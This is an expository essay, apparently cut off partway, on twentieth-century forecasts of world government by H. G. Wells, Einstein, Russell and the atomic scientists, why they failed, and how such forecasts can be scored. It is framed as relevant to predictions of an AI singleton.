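# Twentieth-century predictions of world government, why they failed, and what they imply for predictions of an AI singleton

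## What world government means and what counts as a forecast of it

World government is a single political authority with jurisdiction over the whole Earth and the power to enforce its decisions. No such authority has ever existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea from ancient China, India, Greece and Rome through medieval Christian writers to the campaigns that followed the two world wars. During the twentieth century, a number of well-known novelists, physicists, philosophers and historians not only wished for a world government but predicted one, and some gave dates that have now passed. Their record is relevant to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because some writers expect advanced AI to put the world under a single decision-maker.

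### World government, federation, empire and singleton

Their predictions differed. Many had in mind a world federation, a world government with limited powers, chiefly over weapons and war, whose member states keep the rest. Daley's *HG Wells and the War to End War* illustrates the idea with a June 1945 speech by US President Harry Truman. Truman said that when Kansas and Colorado quarrel over the water of the Arkansas River, they bring suit in the Supreme Court and abide by the decision rather than go to war. He saw no reason why nations could not do the same.

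A world empire puts everyone under one state or ruler, by conquest or by some claimed right. Dante argued for one in *De Monarchia*, written around 1309–13. He reasoned that two rulers of equal rank who disagree need a judge with authority over both, so there must be a supreme judge, the emperor. He also thought that a ruler who already possessed everything would have nothing left to covet. His empire would be a world government but not a federation, since authority would run downward from one man.

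In older texts, "federation" can mean a league. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant recommended a federation of free states, but he meant a pact with no powers like those of a state. Creating such a league would not fulfill a forecast of world federation.

The United Nations (UN) falls short in much the same way. The international lawyer Richard Falk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listed the minimum requirements for world government: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature backed by enforcement, and some central leadership. UN members keep their armies. The Security Council can order action against an aggressor, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order, so the Council cannot act against the strongest states. The Nation's *Atom Bomb*, an article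 on what the new weapon meant for the UN, complained at the start that the organisation's authority rested on a coalition of great powers and that no law bound all nations equally.

"Singleton" is a broader and more abstract term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship could qualify. So could things that are not governments in the ordinary sense, such as a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a universal moral code that its followers enforced on one another.

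A world government may also fail to be a singleton. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach. Under his two conditions, a world empire that could not put down its own rebellious provinces would not be one either. A federation with authority only over weapons is a doubtful case, because it might meet the condition about threats but fail the one about control. A singleton therefore need not be a government, but unlike a world government it must be secure. The UN meets neither definition, although Bostrom counts it and its predecessor, the League of Nations, as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government.

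### Telling a forecast from an appeal, a warning or a plot

People who wrote about world government usually wanted it or feared it, and they often said so while predicting it. Only the claim that it *will* come is a forecast, as distinct from a proposal for what people ought to do, a warning of the harm that will follow if they don't do it, or the plot of an invented story.

Four questions help to sort and then to score such claims:

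- Is there a date? A dated forecast names a time by which the event will have happened, and without one there is no moment at which anybody can call it wrong.
- How confident is the forecaster? Someone who gives an event a 60% chance expects to be wrong four times in ten, so one failure says little against them. Someone who calls the event inevitable has left no such room.
- What is the mechanism, meaning the steps that are supposed to lead from the present to world government? If the forecast fails, the mechanism shows where to look for the fault, and this holds even for forecasts without a date.
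- Is the claim conditional? A conditional forecast has the form "if A does not happen, B will", and it fails only if neither happens.

In a passage that Daley quotes, the English novelist H. G. Wells described the governments of his day as "labouring in the grip of forces that must presently accomplish their final unison". The physicist Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that "a world government must be created". In Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), an atomic war devastates the world in the 1950s and a world state follows.

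Wells's sentence about "final unison" is a forecast. It has a mechanism of a sort, since he observes that myriads of small tribal systems had already fought and merged into 60 or 70 governments, and he expects the same forces to merge these into one. It sets no condition, and "must" suggests near certainty. Its weak point is the date, because "presently" could mean ten years or two hundred.

Einstein also wrote "must", but he used it to express a duty, so his sentence is an appeal rather than a forecast. He could have written it while thinking the chance of success was one in a hundred, and the absence of a world government today does not make it false.

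The novel is not a forecast, even though its date and detailed mechanism make it more specific than the "final unison" sentence. The date only establishes when the story takes place. Wells may well have believed that something similar would happen, but the evidence for that has to come from his non-fiction.

Bostrom's own view includes a confidence level but no date. He holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he calls this "more likely true than not", which means a probability somewhere above one half. As long as intelligent life survives, the absence of a singleton in any given year can't refute him. Some Americans, by contrast, made a forecast with a date in September 1945, when the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) found that 38% thought it probable that somebody would use atomic bombs against the United States within 25 years. No one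 had done so by September 1970, so the forecast was wrong.

Conditional claims cause the most trouble, because after 1945 so many people spoke in them. The Nation's article carried the words "One World or None" in its headline. In 1947 more than 50 world federalist organisations declared at Montreux, in Switzerland, that "Federalism alone can assure the survival of man." Neither slogan says how likely world government is. Write W for world government by some date and D for a catastrophic war by the same date. Someone who asserts "W or D" is committed only to

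P(W) ≥ P(W or D) − P(D).

Suppose someone who says "one world or none" is 90% sure that either world government or war will come, and puts the chance of war at 60%. They must then give world government at least a 30% chance, which is far from predicting it. The slogan predicts world government only if we add the premise that people will choose it once they see it as the way to avoid war. Some forecasters did add that premise. Others were only warning, and it would be unfair to count the absence of world government as their mistake. But if they gave a date and neither world government nor war had come by then, their conditional forecast was wrong.

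### From the empires of 1900 to the United Nations

In 1900, someone looking for signs of world unification could find them in both imperial conquest and international cooperation. A few European empires ruled nearly all of Africa and much of Asia, and Britain alone governed about a quarter of the world's people. Governments had also begun to set up permanent bodies for shared business, such as the Telegraphic Union of 1865 and the Universal Postal Union of 1874. By 1914 there were roughly 450 international organisations.

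After the First World War the victors founded the League of Nations to settle disputes by negotiation and answer aggression collectively. At its largest, in 1934–35, it had 58 members, but the United States never joined. The League had no armed force and relied on the great powers to carry out its decisions, which they were reluctant to do. Germany, Japan and Italy left during the 1930s, and the League did not survive the Second World War, which killed more than fifty million people. In 1945 the victors founded the United Nations and gave the great powers a veto, partly to keep them from leaving. Within weeks after the Charter was signed, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many people concluded that the new organisation was already too weak for its task.

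### The world federalist movement and its decline

For about five years after the war, world government was an ordinary subject of American politics. In February 1947, five groups merged to form the United World Federalists, who wanted to turn the UN into a federation with power over armaments. Daley reports that the organisation had 720 chapters and nearly 50,000 members by the end of the decade, and that 30 state legislatures passed resolutions in favour of world government. He adds that 111 members of Congress, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a 1949 resolution to make the UN's "development into a world federation" a fundamental objective of US foreign policy, but Congress never adopted it.

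Daley works for Citizens for Global Solutions, the successor of the United World Federalists, and his figures probably show the movement at its most impressive. Even by those figures, it was small: fifty thousand members in a country of about 150 million is one person in three thousand. In 1949, six states went beyond expressing support and applied for a convention to amend the US Constitution so that the country could join a world federal government.

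Daley writes that Gallup found in 1947 that 56% of Americans agreed "the UN should be strengthened to make it a world government", which is the movement's best-known number. Fuller wording survives for a very similar question from August 1946, which NORC reprinted in a 1947 report on public opinion. Gallup asked whether the UN should be strengthened to make it "a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations", including those of the United States, and 54% said yes, 24% said no and 22% were undecided. Gallup gives the same 54% in its timeline of polling history.

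That result is striking because the question stated that the American armed forces would come under foreign control. Other polls of the time suggest weaker support. In March 1947 the pollster Elmo Roper reported on a question with three options: give up on international organisation and form separate alliances, keep relying on the UN and try to make it work, or go further and start planning a world government. Only 17% chose the third option. The two results are compatible because Gallup's respondents could only accept or reject a stronger UN, while Roper's could choose to keep the UN they had.

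Support also fell when poll questions named specific sacrifices. In August 1946 Roper found 52% willing for the United States to give up its army and navy and contribute to an international police force if every other country did the same. But that spring, only 39% would accept international atomic inspection at home if it meant that other countries would learn how the United States made its bombs. NORC concluded that Americans backed international organisation in principle but had given "no consistent approval" to genuine world government.

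A simpler reason not to rely on these polls as evidence about forecasting is that pollsters asked what the UN *should* become. Answering yes to Gallup was not a prediction, and neither was the resolution in Congress.

The usual date for the turn is 1949. In April the United States and its allies signed the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, and in August the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. *The Aftermath of War*, a 1955 essay, treats the two events together as the point when post-war euphoria gave way to acceptance of a divided world. Opinion had started to move earlier. Gallup found in the autumn of 1947 that 72% of Americans expected the split with Russia to harm the UN, and by April 1948 it found that 65% favoured a permanent military alliance with Western Europe. An alliance addressed much of the fear that had drawn people to world government, and it didn't require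 Soviet consent or giving up control of the American army.

Soviet leaders rejected the Western plans as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that their opposition made a universal federation infeasible. Some campaigners narrowed their aim. The Atlantic Union Committee, which the American journalist Clarence Streit formed in 1949, proposed a federal union of democracies that other countries could join once they qualified, and Moscow denounced the proposal as a Cold War move. Judging by Roper's 17%, world government probably never had a solid majority for the events of 1949 to destroy. But the prospect that the two strongest states would agree to any such plan did disappear, and the movement lost money and members during the 1950s.

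The idea is still popular in some countries. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021, randomly varying how the proposal was described. With countries weighted equally, a majority rejected a world government when given no details about it, but clear majorities favoured one that was democratic or confined to global issues such as climate change and peace. Support was stronger in poorer, less free and less powerful countries. The United States, whose weapons any world federation would have to control, was the only country where no version won a majority. These results are not quite comparable with Gallup's from 1946, because Gallup asked about strengthening an existing body.

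## Faster transport and larger political units: H. G. Wells

H. G. Wells argued for about forty years that faster transport would eventually lead to a world state. Readers now know him mostly for scientific romances such as *The War of the Worlds*, but he made this argument in both his romances and his political books. He first set it out in *Anticipations* (1901), a non-fiction book about how machinery would change society in the new century.

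### The argument of *Anticipations*

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Railways, steamships and telegraphs, and after them motor vehicles and aircraft, let people trade, travel, give orders and fight over longer distances.
2. States of the old size become too small for their work. Their people depend on distant markets that no national government controls, and distant enemies can reach them.
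3. Larger units take their place. Neighbours either merge by negotiation or fight until one of them predominates.
4. The old governments do not carry out this change. Engineers, scientists, managers and other educated people, on whom a mechanised society depends, gradually discover that they share an aim, and they take over. Wells called this class the New Republic.
5. The merging continues until one state covers the world.

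The fifth step needs its own argument, because the other four would fit a world of three or four very large states equally well. Wells argued that people everywhere already bought and sold in the same markets, and that when bread ran short, Indians starved before the English noticed. "In the economic sense", he wrote, a world state existed already, and national borders only marked out privileges within it. Any political unit smaller than the global market would therefore come under pressure to merge. He thought the trend of forces ran against local systems "however greatly and spaciously conceived".

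Wells had no doubt that the process "will attain to the establishment of one world-state at peace within itself". He compared it to the slow raising of a continent and to a net tightening around a crowd. He thought people's intelligence and courage would affect how much blood they shed on the way, but not the outcome. He was much less definite about when this would happen, and allowed that "centuries of misunderstanding and bloodshed" might come first.

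Wells did date some of the stages leading to a world state. By 2000 he expected three great powers: a federation of white English-speaking peoples, a more or less federal Europe, and a union of some kind taking shape in eastern Asia. The English-speaking federation would have its centre between Chicago and the Atlantic. It would keep a common fleet and rule or protect most of black Africa and most of the non-white parts of the British Empire. By then its statesmen would be discussing with the other powers how to abolish customs barriers and align laws and coinage. Since Wells expected these talks to be still under way in 2000, he must have expected the world state later. *Anticipations* therefore gives no twentieth-century date for world government that could have proved wrong.

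Wells's predictions about the intermediate stages were partly right. He expected a series of wars to shatter or weaken the German Empire, which happened. He also expected sea power to pass from Britain to the United States within two or three decades, but it took about four. He thought the region around the Rhine must unite economically within fifty years. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to pool their coal and steel, and the European Union grew out of that agreement, although its members still have their own armies.

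But the English-speaking federation, which he called probable, never formed, and most of the colonies it was supposed to rule became independent states. Wells gave little weight to the wish for self-government anywhere. He compared Europe's small nations to children sitting with their toys in the middle of a busy road. He also wrote off Russia as an "Abyss" of illiterate peasants, because he thought machinery would make manpower matter less in war. The Soviet Union combined machinery with manpower and became one of the two strongest states in the world.

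### The dates in the novels

The nearer dates for world government come from Wells's fiction. Wells took much of the physics in *The World Set Free* (1914) from *The Interpretation of Radium*, by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged that the story owed long passages to its eleventh chapter. In the novel, atomic bombs wreck the great cities in the 1950s, and the surviving rulers meet at Brissago, above Lake Maggiore, and form a world council. The narrator attributes their strength to the disaster, which had stripped them of their traditions, vanities and rivalries, and insists that they were not exceptional people.

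Here, unlike in *Anticipations*, the old rulers create the world state themselves, persuaded by destruction rather than convenience. After 1945 a number of atomic scientists hoped that fear of the bomb would have the same effect without such a war.

Wells returned to the technicians in his novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933). A ten-year war begins in 1940, an epidemic follows, and most governments go bankrupt or cease to function. The surviving airmen and shipping operators form a Transport Union to help one another. In 1965 they hold a conference at Basra, in Iraq, with a deliberately dull title about "Scientific and Mercantile Communications and Associated Questions". They take over all the world's aerodromes without paying for them and require every aeroplane to register. They treat unregistered aircraft as pirates and boycott regions that shelter them.

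The delegates also plan a new currency modelled on the existing "air-dollar", a note that entitles its holder to transport. One air-dollar pays to carry about ten kilograms, in a cubic metre of space, for 200 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour. To enforce their rules, the delegates set up a police force with about 3,000 aeroplanes and 25,000 men, the strongest armed force in that ruined world.

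An exchange at Basra shows how Wells thought control of transport would turn into political power. A Soviet commissar protests that Moscow will never let the new organisation's aircraft cross its territory. A Russian aviator reminds the commissar that he flew to Basra with the aviator's squadron, and asks how he plans to get home. A government that cannot move its officials, troops or messages cannot enforce its decisions, so whoever runs the aircraft has power over it. But the threat works only because no government has an air force that could challenge the airmen's.

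Wells dates the second Basra conference to 1978. By then, national governments have revived enough to send delegations, and they want to bring the transport organisation under their laws. The British representative wants to protest but cannot find anyone to receive the protest. The technicians stop pretending that they only run a transport business, and an open struggle over who will govern begins.

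Neither novel counts as a forecast, because both are fiction. Wells presents *The Shape of Things to Come* as the notes of a League of Nations official, Dr Philip Raven, who reads a history of the future in his dreams. The narrator says he is "quite open to the idea" that it is only a "speculative spree". The novels are still evidence of how Wells thought the change could happen, and in both it requires a catastrophe.

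### Changing routes, 1928–1945

Between the two novels, Wells published *The Open Conspiracy* (1928), a programme that urged scientists, managers and other capable people to organise in public, treat existing governments as provisional, and put credit, transport and staple production under a world directorate. He gave no date. The book fits a little awkwardly with *Anticipations*, since people have less reason to work for a world state if it will come anyway. Wells could have replied that their work would reduce the bloodshed, but by the end of the 1930s he no longer treated the outcome as settled.

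Steve Ellis's *H. G. Wells, World War II and the New World Order* traces how Wells's thinking changed through 1939 and 1940. In January 1939 Wells published *The Holy Terror*, a novel in which a violent dictator, Rud Whitlow, conquers the world. More civilised associates build up a system of education behind him, and power passes to them after he is assassinated. That summer Wells published *The Fate of Homo Sapiens*, a gloomy non-fiction book. He wrote that it might be "still just possible" to save the species through a worldwide reform of education and knowledge that he called the World Brain, and he placed his clearest hope in America. Otherwise he expected barbarism and then extinction.

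War broke out in September, and by November Wells was cheerful again. In *The New World Order*, which he began to serialise that month, he wrote that "Great Britain has in effect gone socialist in a couple of months". He thought the world might discover that it was already practically a single city. Within a year he had offered a conquering dictator, a reform of education and the unplanned effects of a war as ways to reach world government, which suggests that he held the conclusion more firmly than any of the arguments for it.

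Wells, in *The New World Order* (1940), also gave up the idea of a founding moment. He wrote that there would be no "day of days" because the new order would arrive step by step and in different places, without a founder. He compared this to the history of flying. Less than a third of a century earlier, nearly everybody had thought that heavier-than-air flight was nonsense. Then perhaps twenty thousand people each contributed an idea or a device, word spread that flying was possible, and people flew. In the same way, he wrote, people were beginning to say that world peace was possible.

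The comparison with the aeroplane leaves out the main difficulty of creating a world state, which is that every strong government must consent or be defeated. A single refusal can therefore stop it. Nobody had to give up power for an aeroplane to fly, and once one inventor succeeded, others could copy the design.

Wells expected resistance. He thought people would accept a declaration of human rights for themselves and call it "premature" for everybody else, and that many, "from maharajas to millionaires", would die protesting against the new order. But he described these opponents as a generation of malcontents who would cause delay and inefficiency, and he said little about resistance from governments with armies. Even so, he now added "if ever it is attained", a condition he would not have accepted in 1901.

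Wells published *Mind at the End of Its Tether* in 1945, the year before he died. By then he thought that the end of everything we call life was close and that nobody could escape it. This last forecast has not come true either. In a February 1940 article that Ellis quotes, T. S. Eliot had already written that Wells, by "putting all his money on the near future", was walking close to despair.

### Why people expected aircraft to unite the world

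Between the wars, many people thought aviation would force governments to accept some form of international control. Bombers could reach a capital within hours, and few believed defenders could stop them. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Abolishing air forces would not remove the danger, because a government could convert its airliners into bombers. Civil aviation would therefore need to be controlled too, and an international body would have to do it because aircraft crossed frontiers.

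France proposed a plan along these lines at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Wells describes a related scheme by a small French group under Pierre Denis. A single cosmopolitan company would run air transport, and the League of Nations would control an "Air Force for Mutual Assistance" to police the skies. In Michael Arlen's novel *Man's Mortality*, also published in 1933, an air-transport syndicate dominates the world.

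Wells's fictional historian calls the French scheme "plainly Utopian and impracticable in the face of the sovereign state system". He adds that technicians could revive it only after the European powers had destroyed themselves. Here Wells gives up much of the argument in *Anticipations*, because the states in the novel collapse from war, bankruptcy and disease, not because aircraft have made them too small to survive. The airmen then take over what is left.

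In reality, states survived and kept aviation under national control. A convention signed in Paris in 1919 had already recognised each state's complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. Governments subsidised their own airlines and built up air forces, which they used from 1939 to bomb one another's cities.

The nearest real equivalent to Wells's Basra conference took place in Chicago in late 1944, when more than fifty states met to settle the rules for civil aviation after the war. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international authority own and run the main air routes. The other delegations rejected this, and the resulting convention confirmed each state's sovereignty over its airspace. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common technical standards, but each state decides which foreign airlines may land.

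Flying did need worldwide rules, as Wells and the French planners had said, but governments could agree on those rules by treaty and keep their authority, much as they had for the post in 1874. The need for a service to work across the globe doesn't imply that one authority has to own it, let alone govern everything else.

### How the same techniques strengthened national states

Most of Wells's premises about technology were correct. Transport and communication became far cheaper and faster, governments could cut their people off from world markets only at great cost, and aircraft exposed every large city to attack. But he was wrong about who would gain from the new techniques. Railways could help to govern a continent, but they also helped governments control their existing provinces more closely. With trains, telephones and radio, officials could collect taxes, call up soldiers, run schools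 and broadcast the same speech to every household. These tools were most useful to organisations that already had police, tax offices and the loyalty of a population, and those were mostly national states.

Wells's own evidence from 1939 shows a national government becoming stronger, though he took it as a sign that a world order was approaching. When he wrote that Britain had gone socialist, he was thinking of the evacuation of the cities, the steep rise in income tax and the blackout. The British government imposed all three on its own people to fight another state.

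Orwell (1941) made a similar objection in *Wells, Hitler and the World State*, published in the magazine *Horizon* that August. Orwell began with newspaper articles from the start of the year, in which Wells had written that German air power was "largely spent" and that the German army was not what people imagined. By the time the essay appeared, the Germans had overrun the Balkans and invaded the Soviet Union. Orwell thought Wells had misjudged Hitler because he saw history as a contest between science, order and internationalism on one side and war, nationalism and religion on the other. On that view, Hitler belonged to the past and had to lose.

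Orwell replied that either side could use science. The planning, the steel, the aeroplanes and the state support for research that Wells had hoped for all existed in Nazi Germany, "but all in the service of ideas appropriate to the Stone Age". Orwell wrote that people had expected the aeroplane to civilise the world but had hardly used it except to drop bombs. He exaggerated, since airlines were carrying passengers across oceans by 1939, but he was right that governments had put most of their effort into military uses.

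He also asked what would move people to act. Hitler, he wrote, had persuaded a nation to overwork itself for six years and then fight for two more, while hardly anybody would "shed a pint of blood" for Wells's sensible world-view. Britain had held out mainly through patriotism, and the Russians were fighting in defence of Holy Russia. But Wells's fourth step requires technicians to put their common aim above their governments, as his Russian aviator does when he defies Moscow and calls himself a citizen of the world. With few exceptions, the real engineers and pilots of the 1930s and 1940s worked for their own countries.

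Orwell wrote that none of the five strongest military powers "would think of submitting to such a thing" as a world state, and that repeating that it was desirable did not help bring it about. This objection is weaker against the route in *The Shape of Things to Come*, where nobody has to submit because the powers have already collapsed. But the Second World War at least partly tested that route. It ruined Germany and Japan and exhausted Britain and France, yet the United States and the Soviet Union came out of it stronger than before, and the victors rebuilt the defeated countries as national states. The airmen could have taken over only if every major government had failed at about the same time.

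Orwell thought Wells was "probably right" that a planned society with scientists in control would win "sooner or later", but objected to the assumption that it was "just round the corner". He also credited Wells with seeing that people would soon fly, about a decade before it was technically feasible, and with getting the physical details of the new world surprisingly right. That record may have made Wells's political judgment seem more reliable than it was. He could foresee the aeroplane by judging what engineers could do, but to foresee its political effects he also had to judge what governments and crowds would do with it, and there his contempt for nationalism misled him.

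### Wells's influence on human rights

Wells's defenders dispute the complaint that he never said how to reach a world state. Ellis suggests that Wells's novel *The Holy Terror* arguably answers it, because Wells accepts absolute rule there as a means to the world republic. Ellis admits that the answer is somewhat less persuasive in a novel, which people can read as a military adventure.

Their better argument concerns what Wells achieved as a campaigner. He was certainly influential. The historian Edward Mead Earle, in *H. G. Wells, British Patriot in Search of a World State*, called his hold on the generation that grew up between 1910 and 1920 "almost unique", with only Bernard Shaw and Woodrow Wilson coming close. Orwell wrote that thinking people about his own age were in some sense Wells's creation.

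During the Second World War, Wells used this standing to campaign for a declaration of universal human rights, and Ellis describes the campaign as a key contribution to the UN's declaration of 1948. The lawyer Geoffrey Robertson, whom Ellis quotes, sees Wells as the person most responsible for reviving the idea of human rights in the twentieth century, and ranks *The Rights of Man* (1940) among the century's most influential books.

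Robertson's claim is hard to test, because many other people were drafting declarations in the 1940s and the war gave governments a reason to adopt one. Even if he is right, Wells succeeded as an advocate, not as a forecaster. Wells wanted a declaration of rights to be the fundamental law of a world order, binding on rulers everywhere. The UN's declaration came from an assembly of sovereign governments, was not legally binding, and left each government to apply it at home.

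## Fear of the atomic bomb and government by consent: Einstein, Russell and the scientists

In Wells's *The World Set Free*, the survivors of an atomic war give up their national independence. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, some physicists and writers thought that fear might persuade governments to do the same before such a war. Albert Einstein and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell were the best-known people to argue this, though they disagreed about some of the steps.

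### How a need became a prediction

Put together from what they and others wrote between 1945 and 1961, the argument has five premises:

1. A war fought with atomic weapons would destroy civilisation.
2. As long as sovereign states control their own armed forces, they will sooner or later fight such a war.
3. Only a world government that holds all the major weapons can prevent it.
4. People, including those who run the strongest states, will come to understand this.
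5. Once they understand it, they will create a world government, and they will do it in time.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims about what the weapons can do, how states behave over long periods, and what else might keep the peace. Premise 4 is about what people will come to believe. Premise 5 is about both motives and ability, since each government has to prefer membership to independence and trust that the others will disarm too.

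The factual premises imply only that the alternatives are world government and catastrophe. Lawrence Wittner's *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, in Teaching Social Studies, reports that in January 1946 Einstein said people could have the peace they wanted only under a world government. Premises 4 and 5 are needed to get from that requirement to a prediction of world government. Anyone who accepts the factual premises but doubts that people will act on them should expect catastrophe instead, and in private Einstein leaned towards that view.

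Einstein (1945) wrote to a friend on 12 November that "only bad things can be expected of the future" unless a miracle happened. He thought the great powers' attachment to sovereignty would inevitably lead to an arms race, and the arms race to war. He also saw that fear of atomic war "works in both directions", because it could deter a government from attacking or drive it to attack first. Frightened people might try world government, but they might also build more bombs or look for allies.

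Russell addressed the motives more directly in a speech to the House of Lords on 28 November 1945. He said that "either war stops or else the whole of civilized mankind stops". He hoped the Soviet government could be brought to see that atomic war would destroy the Soviet Union along with everybody else, which he thought was "not a very difficult thing to see". He also thought the machinery for international control of the weapon would be easy to build once governments had the will. Russell (1961) reprinted the speech in full in *Has Man a Future?* and saw nothing in it to withdraw.

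But Russell hoped for Soviet agreement rather than predicting it. In the same speech, he argued that a ban on atomic bombs would be useless if nobody could enforce it, because a government that expected war would lose more by obeying the ban than by breaking it. Every government could therefore fully understand the danger and still refuse to disarm first.

### Einstein's forecast and Reves's theory of war

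In public Einstein was more hopeful. The broadcaster Raymond Swing interviewed him for the *Atlantic Monthly* in the autumn of 1945, and Time reported that Swing had ghost-written the resulting article. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper reprint of the article, Einstein said that wars were inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, though he was not trying to predict when war would come. He did not accept premise 1, at least in its strong form, because he thought that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but that enough thinking people and enough books would survive to restore civilisation.

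Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union commit all their military strength to a world government, and that the United States announce that it was ready to give this government the secret of the bomb. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, to ease its distrust. One negotiator from each country would then settle the text, because Einstein believed that three men could succeed where six or seven would probably fail. Smaller nations could join afterwards or stay out.

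If governments did not agree to this, Einstein believed that world government would come anyway, "in a much more dangerous form", after one power had won the final war and dominated everybody else. His claim is a real forecast because he expected world government whether or not people listened to him, though he gave no date. He was much less sure that fear would bring it about, and wrote only that the bomb "may intimidate the human race into bringing order into its international affairs".

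In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) repeated the forecast more firmly. World government was "certain to come in time", and the question was how much harm reaching it would involve. If a victor imposed it, it could last only through the permanent militarisation of the human race. But after two years of warnings, the public had heard how terrible atomic war would be and had largely put it out of mind. Einstein concluded that logic would not move Americans and that the cause needed the emotional force of a religion. This counts against his forecast that world government could come peacefully, because it shows that people could hear about the danger and still do nothing.

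Einstein acknowledged that the Soviet Union rejected any supranational authority on principle. He proposed inviting the Russians and, if they declined, starting a partial world government without them. It would keep no military secrets, let Soviet observers attend every session, and welcome the Soviet Union whenever it chose to join. Einstein admitted that this was very dangerous. He also opposed letting members secede, so he accepted civil war as one of the risks.

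In his 1945 article, Einstein referred readers to *The Anatomy of Peace*, by the Hungarian-born publisher Emery Reves, for a fuller case. Reves published the book shortly before Hiroshima, so his original argument did not involve the bomb. He argued that war breaks out wherever independent sovereign units come into contact and stops between them once they come under a common sovereign, as when kings ended the private wars of feudal lords. He regarded the unification of the world as inevitable, which made him surer of it than most of the scientists were, but he did not expect fear of the bomb to bring it about. If people would not unite by consent, he wrote, it would be better to hasten unification by conquest than to draw the process out.

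### The atomic scientists

Scientists who had worked on the bomb predicted its spread well. In June 1945 the Franck Report, signed by seven of them, warned the US Secretary of War that a nuclear arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union took four. Many American politicians and officers expected the secret to last much longer.

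Their political statements were more mixed. Soon after the war, the physicist Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago, called world government inevitable. He thought the remaining choice was whether nations would agree on it or fight a catastrophic war to decide who would be master. In "Calling for a Crusade", a 1947 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote that a world government before the end of the century looked very likely, and that the real issue was whether it could come without a third world war. Szilard's forecast was wrong, but it is easier to score than Compton's or Einstein's because he gave both a date and a degree of confidence.

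The chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Teller made appeals instead. Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine in January 1946 that he was a frightened man and wanted to frighten them too. Teller wrote in the *Bulletin* in 1948 that opposing the Soviet Union was not enough and that Americans must work for world government. Within two years he was pressing the American government to build the hydrogen bomb.

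The scientists' movement relied mostly on appeals and explanation. Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in 1946. Its aims, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein*, were to educate the public about nuclear weapons, promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and work towards world peace. The Federation of American Scientists produced a cheap paperback of essays, *One World or None*, which Wittner describes in *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, published by Teaching Social Studies.

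### Russell's three outcomes

In "The Future of Mankind", an essay in his 1950 book *Unpopular Essays*, Russell predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs":

- the end of human life, and perhaps of all life on the planet;
- a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population;
- the unification of the world under a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons of war.

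Russell said he did not know which of these was the most likely, so he did not predict world government. The Japan Times (2016) correctly describes him as treating unification as the only alternative to the other two. He did predict that a world of separately armed states could not last until 2000. This was more than a warning, because he gave a deadline and listed every outcome he thought possible. None of the three had happened by 2000, so he was wrong.

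Russell's prediction allowed only one exception, that something unforeseeable might happen. UnHerd (2021) lists what this could have been, starting with divine providence. Deterrence, which prevents an attack through the ability to retaliate with more damage than the attacker will accept, is the obvious candidate, but it was foreseeable in 1950. Einstein had written in 1947 that the United States must keep atomic bombs to deter an atomic attack, and others had worked out the idea in detail before him.

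Einstein and Russell had also quarrelled in 1947 over what roles the United States and the Soviet Union should play. Russell was then willing to threaten the Soviet Union, a policy that fits with forecasts that one dominant power would unify the world. The philosopher David Blitz describes how the two men came to work together again in 1955. In the manifesto that Russell presented that July, they and nine other signatories, most of them scientists, urged governments to renounce war. They wrote that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", but they did not predict that governments would accept these limitations.

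By 1961, in *Has Man a Future?*, Russell had dropped the date from his prediction. He thought it "practically certain that scientific man will not long survive" if international anarchy continued. But he said he was asking about more than the next ten or even hundred years, and that expedients and luck might carry people through periods of great danger. So the absence of a nuclear war since 1961 does not refute his prediction, which was vaguer than the dated one because "not long" could cover almost any period.

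In the book, Russell also sketched a world constitution, which he called "emphatically not a prophecy". National armies would shrink to police forces. The world authority would recruit its forces everywhere and mix nationalities within each large unit, so that no contingent could defect to its own country, and it would prefer commanders from small states. The world legislature would represent about nine federations, such as China, Latin America, and the United States with Canada, in proportion to their populations. Russell wanted to show that such a constitution was possible, and he left open whether anybody would adopt it.

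Russell quoted Harold Macmillan to show that practical politicians agreed with him. As Minister of Defence in 1955, Macmillan had told the House of Commons that disarmament needed a supranational authority with real power, something like a world government, and that in the long run this was "the only way out for mankind". Two years later Macmillan was prime minister and Britain was testing hydrogen bombs. This is a small piece of evidence against premise 5, because he had accepted most of the argument, at least in words, and still went on arming his country.

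### The Baruch Plan

Governments once negotiated over a scheme of this kind. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, follow the attempt from 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks. Neither took his advice. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly authorised it the following month.

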